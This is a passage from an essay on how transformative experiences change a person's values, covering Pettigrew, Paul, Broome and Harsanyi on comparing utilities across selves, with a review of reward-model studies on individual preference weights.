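Pettigrew cites Bardi and colleagues' 2014 study when he introduces Aneri, who expects police training to make her value conformity more. Bardi and colleagues asked whether people choose settings that fit the values they already have (selection) or come to hold the values of the settings they choose (socialisation). They looked for selection by comparing people's values at the start of a transition with those of a comparison group. They looked for socialisation by measuring the same people's values again later to see whether the averages had moved in the expected direction.

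| Transition | People measured each time | Period | Differences at the start | Later average change in the relevant values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police training in England | 39 | 9 months | More conformity and power, less self-direction than the British population | None significant |
| Degrees in psychology or business | 131 and 65 | Start of first year to start of third | Psychology students higher on benevolence and universalism, lower on power | None significant |
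| Migration from Poland to Britain | 151 | 18 months | More self-direction and stimulation, less power, security, conformity and tradition than people in Poland | Self-direction and power rose |

The police results do not support Aneri's expectation. Over the nine months, the recruits' average score for conformity fell by 0.17 points and their average for self-direction rose by 0.10. Neither change was significant, and the sample was small, at 39 people. But the published means, standard deviations and correlation give a rough 95% interval for the change in conformity, from a fall of 0.38 to a rise of 0.04, so a large average rise over this period is unlikely. Individual recruits may still have changed in opposite directions, as they seem to have done on security, where the correlation between first and second scores was only 0.12.

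The evidence for selection is stronger, though in the police study the recruits and the 912 Britons in the comparison group filled in different questionnaires. The researchers had to convert both sets of answers to a common scale, and some of the difference between the groups could come from the questionnaires. The researchers call the difference small, but the effect sizes they label d match the formula for partial eta squared, which is a share of variance. If so, group membership explains about 7% of the variance in the three relevant values, which is usually considered a medium effect.

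The student study avoids this weakness because both groups answered the same questionnaire. It also addresses the worry that people might adopt the values of a setting between choosing it and arriving. The researchers surveyed 107 prospective students 8 to 11 months before their courses began, and found the same differences between psychology and business.

The migrants provide the best evidence of socialisation. The gap between their ten values and those of Britons of similar age fell from 0.31 soon after arrival to 0.26 and then 0.16, on the same share-of-variance measure. But of the two values that changed significantly, only power moved towards the British average. Self-direction started close to that average and rose past it, perhaps because the migrants had new opportunities to act independently. Bardi and colleagues suggest that values change more when more of a person's life changes.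 This is plausible because a police officer can still pursue self-direction in her hobbies, but the three groups also differed in many other ways.

None of this shows whether only the weights changed. A migrant whose self-direction score rises may care more about the same thing, or may now mean something different by self-direction. The questionnaire records a higher score for self-direction in both cases.

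### When is a bad fit evidence against shared utilities?

Choices can provide a stricter test. Researchers fit a model to some of a person's choices and see how well it predicts the rest. If people differ only in weights, a model with the same features for everyone and individual weights should predict those choices as well as one that lets people differ in other ways.

In *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, Cao, Nock and Davis (2026) simulated people who chose between pairs of options by one of five rules, including taking a weighted sum, picking the option closest to an ideal point, and comparing attributes in order of importance. Flexible models generally predicted the choices better than a standard model with linear weights. In a case study of real choices about energy policy, a type of neural network performed best.

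A flexible model's success is not by itself evidence against shared utilities. One of the simulated rules applies the same curve, tanh, to every attribute before weighting it. People who follow this rule share utilities, namely the curved attributes, even though they do not maximise a weighted sum of the raw ones. People with different ideal points can also share utilities. If someone's utility for an amount x is −β(x − d)², where d is her ideal amount, it is a weighted sum of x and x² plus a constant, so people with different ideals differ only in their weights, as the customers who ordered curries did. McFadden and Train's theorem is the reason to fix the features in advance.

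The rule that takes attributes in order is a bigger problem for the claim that people's values differ mainly in weights. Suppose a person chooses the job with the higher salary, unless the salaries differ by less than 0.2, in which case she chooses the job with more independence. Three jobs score (0, 1), (0.15, 0.5) and (0.3, 0) on salary and independence. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of independence, but prefers the third to the first because of salary. Her preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can describe them, whatever features it weights. The simulations show that a model could detect such people, but they don't show how many there are.

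### Learned features and individual weights

Much recent work on shared features comes from training chatbots. Developers use a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers a person will prefer. Most reward models treat everyone alike, but several groups have proposed giving each person u her own weights w_u on features that everyone shares. The probability that she prefers one answer to another then follows the same logit formula used to model choices among cars or journeys, but the program learns the features from everyone's pooled judgements.

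Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, tested this approach on simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. The program was not given these properties, but with 32 learned features and ten judgements from a new rater, it predicted about 70% of that rater's other judgements. Non-linear models did poorly, probably because ten judgements were too few to fit their extra parameters. But the raters' preferences were weighted sums by construction, so there was no further structure for a richer model to capture.

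*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) compared a model that gives each user individual weights with a more flexible model and an ideal-point model. Language models played the users, who had traits such as liking long or short answers. After ten answers from a new user, the individual-weights model scored 83%, the more flexible model 80%, and the ideal-point model 59%. The test put the ideal-point model at a disadvantage, because each trait pushed a user towards one extreme and no user wanted answers of medium length. In another dataset, also with simulated judgements, using more than six shared features improved predictions very little.

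In a further test, 28 real volunteers preferred personalised answers to the chatbot's default ones 67% of the time (95% interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This doesn't show that individual weights explain the preference, because the volunteers might have shared a taste that the default answers didn't satisfy. To rule this out, we would need to compare answers based on each person's weights with answers based on the group's average weights.

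Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, made this kind of comparison for predictions, using real people's judgements. They wrote each person's weights as a group average plus a personal deviation, w_u = w̄ + δ_u, and checked whether predictions got worse when they set every deviation to zero. They used judgements from 200 people in the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 225 each, and from the PRISM dataset, which has more people but far fewer judgements per person.

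The personal deviations did not reliably improve predictions in either dataset. On Community Alignment, removing them changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Restricting the analysis to people with at least 200 judgements did not change the result. For people who were not in the training data, personal weights fitted to five judgements gave slightly worse predictions than the group average.

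Eldagla and colleagues also ran an earlier method from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which does not allow negative weights. The table gives both methods' accuracy on held-out choices. An existing reward model scored 64% on the Community Alignment data without being fitted to it.

| Judges | Method | Shared features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people (Community Alignment) | Eldagla and colleagues | 1 to 20 | About 67% throughout |
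| Real people (Community Alignment) | Bose and colleagues | 1 | About 64% |
| Real people (Community Alignment) | Bose and colleagues | 5 to 20 | About 61% |
| Simulated people with opposed tastes | Eldagla and colleagues | 1 | 89% |
| Simulated people with opposed tastes | Bose and colleagues | 1 | 51% |
| Simulated people with opposed tastes | Bose and colleagues | 2 | 89% |

The last two rows illustrate the earlier result about exactly opposed agents, who need a second shared utility if weights can't be negative. In the real data, extra features made Bose and colleagues' method worse because it used them to memorise the choices it trained on, fitting 99.5% of them. Eldagla and colleagues also found that the code released with the method formatted preferred and rejected answers differently, so a program could tell them apart by their brackets and commas. With this error, accuracy on held-out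 choices was about 98%, which would have looked like excellent evidence for shared features. Correcting it reduced accuracy to 59%.

A method that finds no personal differences may be too weak to detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested their method on the simulated people, where personal weights raised accuracy from 52% to 91%. They also added an artificial disagreement to the PRISM data, and the method detected it. But one feature captured most of the disagreement in the simulated group, giving 89% accuracy by itself. The method could still miss subtler differences, and the researchers do not conclude that people lack individual preferences.

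### What would count against the reduction

The findings on real judgements give little support to the claim that people's values differ mainly in weights, because they don't show people differing in weights. They don't refute it either, because we don't know why the model gets a third of the choices wrong. The model may be missing stable differences between people, or people may choose inconsistently.

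Asking people the same questions twice would help show how accurate a model could be. If each person picks her more likely answer 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, she will repeat her choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a perfect model would predict 90% of her choices. A model with 67% accuracy would then fall well short of that limit. If people repeated their choices only 56% of the time, 67% would be about as good as any model could do.

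If people do turn out to be consistent, we can fix a short list of features and compare a model in which people differ only in their weights with one that also lets each person have her own curves and combinations of features. We would have evidence against the reduction if the second model predicted new choices clearly better and adding a few more shared features to the first did not remove the difference. We would also have evidence against it if accuracy kept rising until there were nearly as many features as people, because with that many features, weights can represent any group.

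Even a good result for chatbot answers would be weak evidence about careers or children. To study those, we would need to offer the same people the same choices between jobs or ways of life, including some gambles, before and after the change. If, before joining the police, Aneri was indifferent between two gambles with the same expected conformity and self-direction, but she strongly preferred one afterwards, new weights on those two features could not explain the change.

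## Do shared utilities make the values of different selves comparable?

Suppose Aneri passes tests like these, and her two selves differ only in how much weight they give to conformity and self-direction. If she wants to take both selves into account when choosing between the police and conservation, she still has to compare what one would gain with what the other would lose. The features they share do not give her a scale for that comparison.

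Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 produce the same preferences as weights of 1.1 and 0.9, so Aneri's weights add up to 1 both before and after police training only because we chose to write them that way.

### One choice on four scales

The choice of scale matters only when we combine the two selves' utilities. Suppose Aneri takes a plain average of their utilities for each job, leaving aside whether she should. The table shows the result on four scales, each of which leaves both selves' preferences unchanged.

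| Scale | Police, average | Conservation, average |
|---|---|---|
| Each self's weights sum to 1 | 0.5725 | 0.6325 |
| Each self's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the two jobs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each self's utilities run from 0 to 1 over the two jobs and the third post | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Weights sum to 1 now and to 5 after police training | 1.8925 | 1.8725 |

With weights that sum to 1, Aneri's present self prefers conservation by 0.16 and the officer prefers the police by 0.04. Multiplying the officer's utilities by a positive number a changes her difference to 0.04a but leaves her preferences unchanged, so the police job has the higher average whenever a is more than 4. Rescaling each self's utilities so that the two jobs differ by 1 has the same effect as setting a to 4, so the jobs tie.

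We could avoid choosing units by multiplying the selves' gains over some fallback job instead of adding their utilities. Both jobs' products then contain the factor a, so it doesn't affect which is higher. But the result depends on the fallback. If the fallback is the third post, conservation has the higher product, 0.073 against 0.047. If it is a job that scores 0.76 on conformity and 0 on self-direction, the police job has the higher product, 0.0035 against 0.0027. To defend one fallback over another, Aneri would have to explain why it is the right zero for both selves, which again requires comparing them.

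Economists call this difficulty the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons. If Caro wants free access to wilderness and Don wants free libraries, a government that can afford only one needs to know whose desire is stronger, but it cannot tell from each person's preferences alone. Pettigrew, who gives this example, says that the philosopher R. A. Briggs first raised the same problem for the selves of one person in 2015. It arises there because the scales of a person's utility functions before and after a transformative experience are as unrelated as Caro's and Don's.

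The two problems differ somewhat. An officer can remember how much she used to dislike taking orders, but Don can't remember having Caro's preferences, because he has never been her. Aneri, however, has to choose before she has been an officer, and L. A. Paul argues that people cannot imagine what it would be like to have the values a transformative experience would give them. Aneri's choice also determines which later self will exist, while Caro and Don exist whichever project the government funds.

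### What might two selves have in common?

We could put both selves on one scale by finding two points at which they match. Let U be the present self's utility function and V any function that represents the later self's preferences. On the common scale, the later self's utilities must be aV + b for some positive a. If outcome x is as good for the present self as outcome y is for the later one, then U(x) = aV(y) + b. A second match at a different level gives a second equation, and the two equations determine a and b.

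The zero-one rule gives each self's worst outcome 0 and her best 1. This assumes that the two worst outcomes are equally bad for the selves who rank them, and that the two best are equally good. The first three rows of the table all use this rule. Weights that sum to 1 assign 0 to an imaginary job that scores zero on both features and 1 to a job with full marks on both, so the rows differ only in which jobs they cover. Including the third post breaks the tie in favour of conservation, even though neither self would take that post.

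Applying the rule to every outcome a person can think of does not help much. Pettigrew imagines a man, Michael, who keeps thinking up worse torments. Suppose lemon ice cream is halfway between his worst and best outcomes, and he then imagines something as far below the old worst outcome as the best is above it. His utility for the ice cream rises from 0.5 to 0.75, though he wants it no more than before. New parents can now imagine losing this particular child, so the rule would likewise raise their utility for much of the rest of life. Pettigrew allows that some people feel happier the further they are from the worst they can imagine, which may explain why reports of well-being recover after a calamity, but he thinks such reports do not measure how much people value their situation.

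Perhaps we can set a common scale using outcomes that a person values the same before and after the change. The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed this approach for people unsure which moral theory is true. Rival theories of rights disagree about how bad various violations are, but they agree about outcomes without violations, so two such outcomes can fix a common scale. Similarly, Aneri presumably likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much after police training as before.

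Pettigrew argues that these cannot be her fixed points, because the value of the outcome "eating chocolate ice cream" includes the value of the life she eats it in. Suppose chocolate adds 0.02 to her utility whatever her job, and she now thinks the two jobs equally likely. On the scale where weights sum to 1, eating chocolate is worth 0.585 to her now, which is her average utility for the two jobs plus 0.02. The officer knows she is in the police, so for her it is worth 0.68.

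Pettigrew also thinks that no complete description of a life would have the same utility for both selves, since the officer would value any life that involves conformity more than Aneri does now and any life without it less. This is too strong, because gains and losses can cancel out. On the same scale, a gamble with a one-eighth chance of the police job and a seven-eighths chance of conservation is worth 0.625 to both selves. The problem is that we needed the scale to find this gamble. If we doubled the officer's utilities, the two selves would no longer value the gamble equally, although neither's preferences would have changed.

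When Aneri says her taste in ice cream has not changed, she probably means that having chocolate instead of vanilla, with everything else the same, adds as much to her life as it used to. If flavour is a shared utility whose weight has stayed the same, it seems to give her two selves a common unit, because we can measure the other weights against it. Suppose her weights on conformity, self-direction and flavour are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.02 before she trains as an officer and 0.8, 0.2 and 0.02 afterwards. Multiplying the later weights by 0.6875 gives 0.55, 0.1375 and 0.01375, which represent her later preferences just as well. But these weights describe someone who cares about conformity as much as ever and cares less about both self-direction and ice cream. We can hold the weight on any shared utility fixed in this way, and her preferences do not show which weight really stayed the same.

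If the same selves count whichever option Aneri takes, a common unit is enough, because moving the zero of one self's scale adds the same amount to every option. But if she goes into conservation, she will keep her present values, and the self she would have become as a police officer will never exist. Pettigrew therefore counts only the selves that each life contains. With equal weight for the present and later selves, the police job averages 0.5725 and conservation 0.645. Adding 0.2 to all of the officer's utilities doesn't change her preferences or her unit, but it raises the police average to 0.6725, which is above conservation's.

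Pettigrew's own solution, matching intervals, supplies both a zero and a unit. Aneri compares how much her valuation of an outcome has changed with the gap between two outcomes on her old scale. Suppose that, as a police officer, she judges that police work has gained 0.16, conservation's entire former lead over it, and that conservation has lost an eighth as much. On her old scale, her utilities are now 0.645 for the police job and 0.625 for conservation. Averaging over only the selves that exist in each life gives 0.565 for the police job and 0.645 for conservation.

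Pettigrew considers this a reasonable demand, because people need only compare differences and never have to judge the absolute strength of a desire. But comparing an old desire with a new desire for the same thing is already a comparison between selves. An officer who can tell that police work has risen in value to her by 0.16 could also have told if its value had not changed, which would have given her a fixed point. The advantage of matching intervals is that she does not have to find outcomes whose value has stayed the same. She still has to remember accurately how strongly she used to want things, and Aneri has to predict the officer's judgement when she has not yet become an officer.

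A rough judgement may be enough. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains* (Pivato 2011) covers cases where we can compare only some gains, whether between different people or between one person's states at different times. In one of Pivato's rankings, a change is at least as good as another if its total gain is at least as large on every utility function that fits the comparisons we can make. Suppose Aneri counts both selves whichever job she takes, and can say only that a is between a half and 2. Conservation has the higher total throughout that range, because the police job's total is higher only if a is more than 4.

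### Putting the causes of taste into the outcome

Harsanyi hoped to obtain a common scale from preferences alone, using extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a set of tastes. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of two diners. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. If she can rank all such combinations, and lotteries over them, the gambling test gives a single utility function that covers both diners. We can use it to compare how well off they are and how much a change of dish matters to each.

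Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense, though they may sound too strange to be real. People can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and a sick person can prefer to be well even if nobody can cure them. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has pointed out that Makena could not possibly be identical to Laurence, so it is unclear what she is supposed to prefer. This problem hardly arises for Aneri, who really could become the officer. Adler does not abandon the approach, and his *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (2014) offers a substantially revised version of Harsanyi's account.

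Makena's extended preferences give only Makena's view of how the two lives compare. Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences must be the same, which would give one scale for everyone. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm set out the reasoning. If two people's preferences differ, something about the people must explain the difference, and Kolm proposed adding that cause to the description of what they have preferences about. Once the description includes every cause of disagreement, he thought, all members of a society would share a "fundamental preference". The economist Kenneth Arrow likewise wanted to count the ability to enjoy wine as a good alongside the wine. Stigler and Becker do something similar when they treat a household's music capital as an input to a fixed utility function.

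If this worked, Aneri's weight on conformity would be one more fact about her situation, and both of her selves would have the same preferences over combinations of a job and a set of weights.

### Broome's objection

According to Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, the argument confuses what produces a preference with what the preference is about. He gives the example of a person whose life contains an amount of comfort c and an amount of excitement e, and who cares more about comfort as her age t increases:

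U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

Dividing by t/100 gives another function that represents the same preferences at every age:

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

Suppose she has 20 units of comfort and 10 of excitement. Between the ages of 25 and 50, U rises from 2.48 to 2.65 and V falls from 9.90 to 5.30 (using natural logarithms). Both functions represent only how she trades comfort against excitement at each age, so the rise in U doesn't mean that she likes getting older, nor does the fall in V mean that she hates it.

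Broome finds the same error in a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In a simple version, the more whisky a person drank in the past (w₁), the keener she is on whisky now. We can write her present utility for whisky w₂ and bread b₂ as w₁w₂ + b₂ or, equally well, as w₂ + b₂/w₁. Yaari assumed that one history is better for her than another if it raises her utility function for at least one time and lowers it for none. But a larger w₁ raises the first function and lowers the second, and she may not care how much she used to drink.

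Harsanyi's argument goes wrong in the same way. The same function gives everyone's extended preferences once we specify the causes acting on them. But it contains a different ranking for each set of causes and no way to compare the rankings. Broome prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because he thinks adding to knowledge is worthwhile. He knows he would think otherwise if he were an adviser. Even when the description of the adviser's life includes the adviser's values, Broome ranks the two lives by his own.

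### Do weights avoid the objection?

Broome's example is already a weights representation, with log c and log e as the shared utilities and age affecting only their weights. We should therefore expect the objection to apply to Aneri as well. Let w be her weight on conformity. Both of the following functions represent her preferences at any positive w:

U = wC + (1 − w)S

V = U/w = C + (1/w − 1)S

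| | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| U, before training (w = 0.55) | 0.485 | 0.645 |
| U, after training (w = 0.8) | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| V, before training | 0.88 | 1.17 |
| V, after training | 0.825 | 0.775 |

On U, the officer seems slightly better off in the police (0.66) than Aneri would now be in conservation (0.645). On V, the officer seems much worse off (0.825 against 1.17). Even the value of the police job alone rises after training if we use U and falls if we use V.

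More generally, if v₁, …, vₖ are the shared utilities, every function of the form

m(w) × (w₁v₁ + … + wₖvₖ) + b(w)

represents the same preferences for each list of weights w, provided m(w) is positive. The weights representation supplies the sum in brackets. To compare selves with different weights we also need m(w) and b(w), and preferences over jobs do not determine them.

We could ask Aneri directly to compare combinations of jobs and weights. Her answers would express genuine extended preferences, since weights would be among the things she compares, and would give us m(w) and b(w). But she would answer from her present values. She may prefer conservation with her present weights to police work with the officer's weights, while the officer prefers the reverse. Broome's explanation of such disagreements should be familiar to anyone who believes in shared utilities. He thinks that life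 contains different sorts of good, that people can reasonably weight them differently, and that no objective scale ranks every pair of lives. If he is right, people who differ only in their weights will often have different extended preferences because of that difference.

Broome returned to the subject in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, 2008). Harsanyi had suggested a way to compare what he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat. He would ask how much he would benefit from the boat if he had his friend's skill and took up sailing as a regular hobby. Broome replies that the answer is an estimate of how much good the boat would do, so there must be a fact about that good before Harsanyi forms any preference. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters can accept this, but then pleasure provides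 the common scale and extended preferences only reflect it.

In the same volume, the economist Ken Binmore argues that extended preferences will converge in the long run, because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. In his model, people end up attributing stronger preferences to those with more bargaining power. Dividing goods to maximise total utility would then give the powerful as much as they could have won in a free-for-all. Broome objects that this might explain why people agree, but gives no reason to think they are right.

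### Whose extended preferences count?

Greaves and Lederman also deny that all well-informed and rational people must have the same extended preferences, at least on the usual undemanding view of rationality. They argue that any theory that bases comparisons of well-being on extended preferences will either fail to respect people's preferences about their own lives, leave a huge number of lives incomparable, or make the link between preference and well-being holistic and ungrounded. They conclude that people who equate well-being with satisfied preferences should look for another basis for comparisons.

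Aneri faces a similar difficulty. If her two selves have opposite extended preferences about the two lives, any strict ranking of those lives contradicts one self's preferences. If we keep only the comparisons on which the selves agree, we cannot say which life is better.

Sharing weights within a limited area does not remove such conflicts. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while the person's tastes stay fixed, from extended preferences, which also rank the tastes themselves. Two gourmands may enjoy the same dishes to the same degree, and so choose alike from every menu, even though one of them would rather lose his taste for fine dining and acquire one for music. Voorhoeve thinks extended preferences are important to a person's welfare, because being committed to a friend or a cause includes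 wanting to go on caring about them.

Voorhoeve's main case is an artist who might acquire a banker's preferences. He scores each combination of a situation and a set of preferences from 0 to 1, using the gambling test. By the artist's present preferences, life as a struggling artist scores 0.8, and life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences scores 0.3. By the banker's preferences, the banker's life scores 1. If we judge each life by the preferences he would have in it, he gains by becoming a banker, but his present wish not to become such a person gets no weight. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, he loses, but we would be measuring the banker's welfare by values he no longer holds. Comparing 0.8 with 1 also requires the zero-one rule's assumption that the best outcomes for the artist and the banker are equally good.

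Voorhoeve is concerned with justice rather than personal choice. He assumes that a pluralistic society needs a public standard of welfare that people can recognise as covering what they want and that does not favour any one reasonable view of the good life. Since both ways of scoring a change of preferences have serious drawbacks, he suggests using a list of goods and conditions that people with different conceptions of welfare all recognise as valuable.

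With such a list, we could say that a life with more of everything on it is better, whoever is living it and whatever weights she has. To compare the police with conservation, we would also need public weights. If conformity and self-direction were both on the list and had equal weight, the police job would score 0.45 and conservation 0.65 for every self. A government might have good reason to adopt such weights, since it has to apply one standard to people with different values. Aneri's reason to use them is less clear, because they match neither what she cares about now nor what she would care about as an officer.

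## What can a person know beforehand about the values she will have?

No real applicant knows exactly how police training would change her weights, though we have supposed so far that Aneri does. Paul argues further that before a transformative experience, a person can't work out at all how good its outcomes would be for her.

### Paul's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. To choose rationally, a person must compare what her options are worth to her, so she must assign a utility to each outcome they might have.
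2. In a choice such as whether to have a child, an outcome's utility depends heavily on what it would be like for her to live through it. Paul calls this part of the utility its subjective value.
3. She can assess subjective value only by imagining the outcome from the inside, and she can do that only if she has had an experience of the same kind.
4. A transformative experience is of a kind she has never had.

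If all four are true, a childless person can't rationally choose to become a parent. She can't rationally decide against it either, since she would need to know what she was turning down.

A person may already know a lot about having children, including what they cost and how little their parents sleep. But Paul argues that the part she doesn't know could outweigh everything else, according to Villiger's (2024) survey, *Transformative Experience*. Suppose the known features favour staying childless by 5 units, but the subjective value of parenthood could lie anywhere from −20 to 20. Then the known features don't settle which option is better.

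The first premise concerns how a person reasons as well as what she does. Pettigrew imagines someone who takes an umbrella because Mary Poppins would have taken one. If taking it happens to maximise his expected utility, he has made the right choice for a silly reason. We might call him rational if we judge only his choice, but not if we also judge his deliberation. Similarly, a woman who has a child on a whim may maximise her expected utility, but Paul objects that she could not have reached that choice by reasoning.

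### Choosing to find out

Paul proposes that people make these choices by deciding whether they want the discovery itself. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and many hate, can't decide by asking whether she will enjoy it, but she can ask whether she wants to find out what it tastes like, however it tastes. A prospective parent can likewise ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become.

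Pettigrew points out that eating durian and discovering its taste are the same act with the same outcomes, so describing the act as discovery leaves the unknown utility unknown. Paul's proposal works only if the person also ignores everything about the outcome except the value of discovering something. Pettigrew sees no better reason to do that than to ignore everything except the outcome's moral value, or to ignore only the part she can't assess.

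Villiger's survey adds further objections. If an unknown subjective value can outweigh the cost of raising a child, it can presumably outweigh the value of a discovery too. The proposal is also little help to someone choosing between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a religious order, because both would teach her something new. Curiosity is a good enough reason to try durian, because the worst result is an unpleasant taste. Whether it justifies risking years of regret depends on how likely and how bad the regret would be, which Paul says a person can't know.

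### Later utilities as uncertain facts

Pettigrew and several other philosophers argue that a person can take a utility into account without knowing what it is. Expected utility theory is a theory of choice under uncertainty, and a person can be uncertain about herself as well as about the world. Their reply, the fine-graining response, divides the possible states of the world more finely, so that each one specifies how much utility the outcome would have for her. They replace "I become a parent" with "I become a parent and it has utility 8 for me", "I become a parent and it has utility −7 for me", and so on. She knows the utility of each of these because it is part of the description. She doesn't know which of them is true, but she can assign a probability to each.

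Pettigrew imagines a survey in which 70% of parents assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. To complete the calculation, let the high utility be 8, the low one −7, and the utility of remaining childless 2. If the survey is her only evidence, the expected utility of becoming a parent is

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−7) = 3.5.

This is more than 2, so she should become a parent. If p is her probability of having the high utility, the expected utility of parenthood is 15p − 7, and parenthood is better whenever p is above 0.6. She needs only a list of possible utilities and some evidence about which is hers, so she can decide without imagining what parenthood is like.

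She can combine uncertainty about her values with ordinary uncertainty about what will happen. If only 12% of adoption applications succeed, and a failed one leaves her utility at 2, applying has an expected utility of 0.12 × 3.5 + 0.88 × 2 = 2.18. If her values may change over time, the states can also specify her local utilities at each stage of her life, though she must then decide how much weight to give each stage.

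The calculation assumes that other parents' utilities are on her scale. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, stresses that this is a large assumption. She cannot interpret a stranger's utility of 8 until she can match two of his utilities with two of hers, for the same reason that Aneri could not compare her utilities with the officer's. Suppose that the parents who regret their choice lose twice as much, on her scale, as she assumed. The gap between 2 and −7 doubles, so the low utility becomes −16 and the expected utility of parenthood falls to 0.8. She should now stay childless, although the survey results have not changed.

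Surveys usually avoid the problem by asking for ratings, for example on a scale from 1 ("extremely unliked") to 7 ("extremely liked"). Villiger notes that the steps between ratings may not be equal, that people may understand the words differently, and that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value to them. Ratings are still some evidence. They can show that hardly anyone enjoys an experience, but they may not be good enough when opinion is divided.

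Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, doubts that the gambling test can measure some of these utilities, because it relies on how much a person would like to have an outcome for certain. Part of what a mountaineer values in reaching a summit is that she might have failed, and a guaranteed summit would be a different and poorer experience. Randell thinks the same is true of becoming a teacher, since a teacher who might have become jaded like some of her colleagues can take pride in not having done so. We could write the risk into the outcome, as "reaching the summit after a real chance of failure", but the mountaineer would then have to judge how much she would like to have that for certain, and it is hard to know what she is being offered. A realist already regards the test as fallible, and so has reason to look for other evidence of how much the mountaineer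 values the climb.

### Is it still her own choice?

Paul accepts that a person can do the calculation, but objects to where the probabilities come from. I can choose between chocolate and strawberry ice cream by remembering eating both and imagining eating them again, but a prospective parent who relies on a survey is using evidence about other people. Paul thinks that making a major decision this way is inauthentic because it leaves out the chooser's own point of view, and she compares it to letting society's norms decide. She would call the decision inauthentic even if the person somehow learned the correct utility without being able to imagine the outcome. She does not object to using other people's opinions to choose between Marmite and Vegemite, where little is at stake.

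Pettigrew replies that the prospective parent consults a survey to find out about herself, not to defer to the majority. If she learned that everyone in the sample had very different tastes from hers in all other matters, she would throw the survey out. That difference wouldn't matter if she were deferring to them.

Paul's own exceptions also weaken her case. According to Villiger's survey, she allows that a person can authentically refuse heroin, which she has never tried, because the evidence about its long-term effects is so clear. If so, relying on other people's experience doesn't by itself make a choice inauthentic. The evidence about parenthood is mixed, but a person can account for that by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes.

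Moss also objects to these probabilities because she thinks they are not knowledge. In her view, a degree of confidence can be knowledge, just as a belief can. For example, I can know that a biased coin is 60% likely to land heads. You may be equally confident because an expert told you so, but if the expert made the number up, you don't know it. Moss thinks statistics about a broad group often fail to give knowledge about one of its members. About 0.7% of people will die in the next year, but you don't know that a particular man of 35 has a 0.7% chance of dying, because you can't rule out that the figure for men his age is different. She adds that when the stakes are high, only probabilities we know can give us reasons to act.

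The prospective parent is in this position if she can't rule out that adoptive parents, or parents with as little family support as she has, answer the survey differently. Suppose she knows only that her chance of the high utility is between 50% and 80%. The expected utility of parenthood is then between 0.5 and 5, and the utility of remaining childless is 2. If an option is permissible whenever it is best on some probability in the range, she may do either. If an option must be best on every probability in the range, neither is permissible.

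Pettigrew replies that Moss's problem is not special to transformative experience. A doctor whose treatment cures 98% of patients can't rule out a different figure for the patient in front of her either. He also argues that copying a single statistic isn't even justified when you know that other groups may matter, so we can explain the mistake without the idea of probabilistic knowledge. His remedy is to include the uncertainty about groups in the calculation. If the woman is an anxious person, and thinks it equally likely that 50% or 80% of anxious parents assign the high utility, her probability should be 65%. The expected utility of parenthood is then 2.75, and she can act on it.

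Requiring knowledge would be too demanding, since nobody knows all the causes that affect the chance of rain. But Moss's worry shows how fragile the result can be. If the woman thought the 50% figure twice as likely as the 80% one, her probability would be 60%, and the two options would tie. She may have little evidence for either view. Pettigrew's method lets her reach a justified decision but doesn't make that decision much more secure.

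### Is Paul's target standard decision theory?

Many decision theorists are constructivists, who hold that a person's utilities only summarise her preferences. According to Villiger's survey, Yoaav Isaacs argues that transformative choices pose no special problem on this view, because the person consults her present preferences and treats the experience as one more source of uncertainty.

This criticism is right about the theorems, which Paul's argument doesn't challenge, but constructivism doesn't help someone who is still forming the preference she needs. Paul can also answer the claim that preferences come first by saying that a person who can't grasp an outcome may have no real preference about it. In that case her ranking is incomplete, and there may be no single utility function that summarises it.

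Another criticism in the same survey is more serious for Paul. She requires imaginative acquaintance with an outcome for a preference to be either rational or authentic. A woman who has always wanted a child formed that wish without being able to imagine having one, so by Paul's standard it was never authentic. Paul therefore can't object that discouraging survey results would make the woman give up an authentic preference for an inauthentic one. Paul can say at most that no choice about parenthood meets her standard, whether or not the person has seen any statistics.

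### How much does it matter what an outcome is like?

Reuter and Messerli question the second premise. They collected data on how people make transformative decisions and found that subjective value often plays only a minor part. They also set out when such decisions can be rational and when they probably are, and conclude that people have a good chance of choosing rationally.

A simple model, not theirs, shows why it matters how much weight a person gives to subjective value. Suppose the known features of emigrating make it 3 units better than staying. What emigrating would be like adds λs, where s is its unknown subjective value, between −1 and 1, and λ is the weight she gives to that value. If λ is 2, emigrating is better by at least 1 unit, so she can choose it without knowing s. If λ is 5, emigrating could be up to 2 units worse than staying, so she can't decide from the known features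 alone.

Paul's claim about swamping amounts to saying we can't assume λ is small. The data do not refute this. People may pay little attention beforehand to what parenthood is like because they can't imagine it, and come to care about it a great deal later. λ is itself a weight, so the experience may change it along with the other weights.

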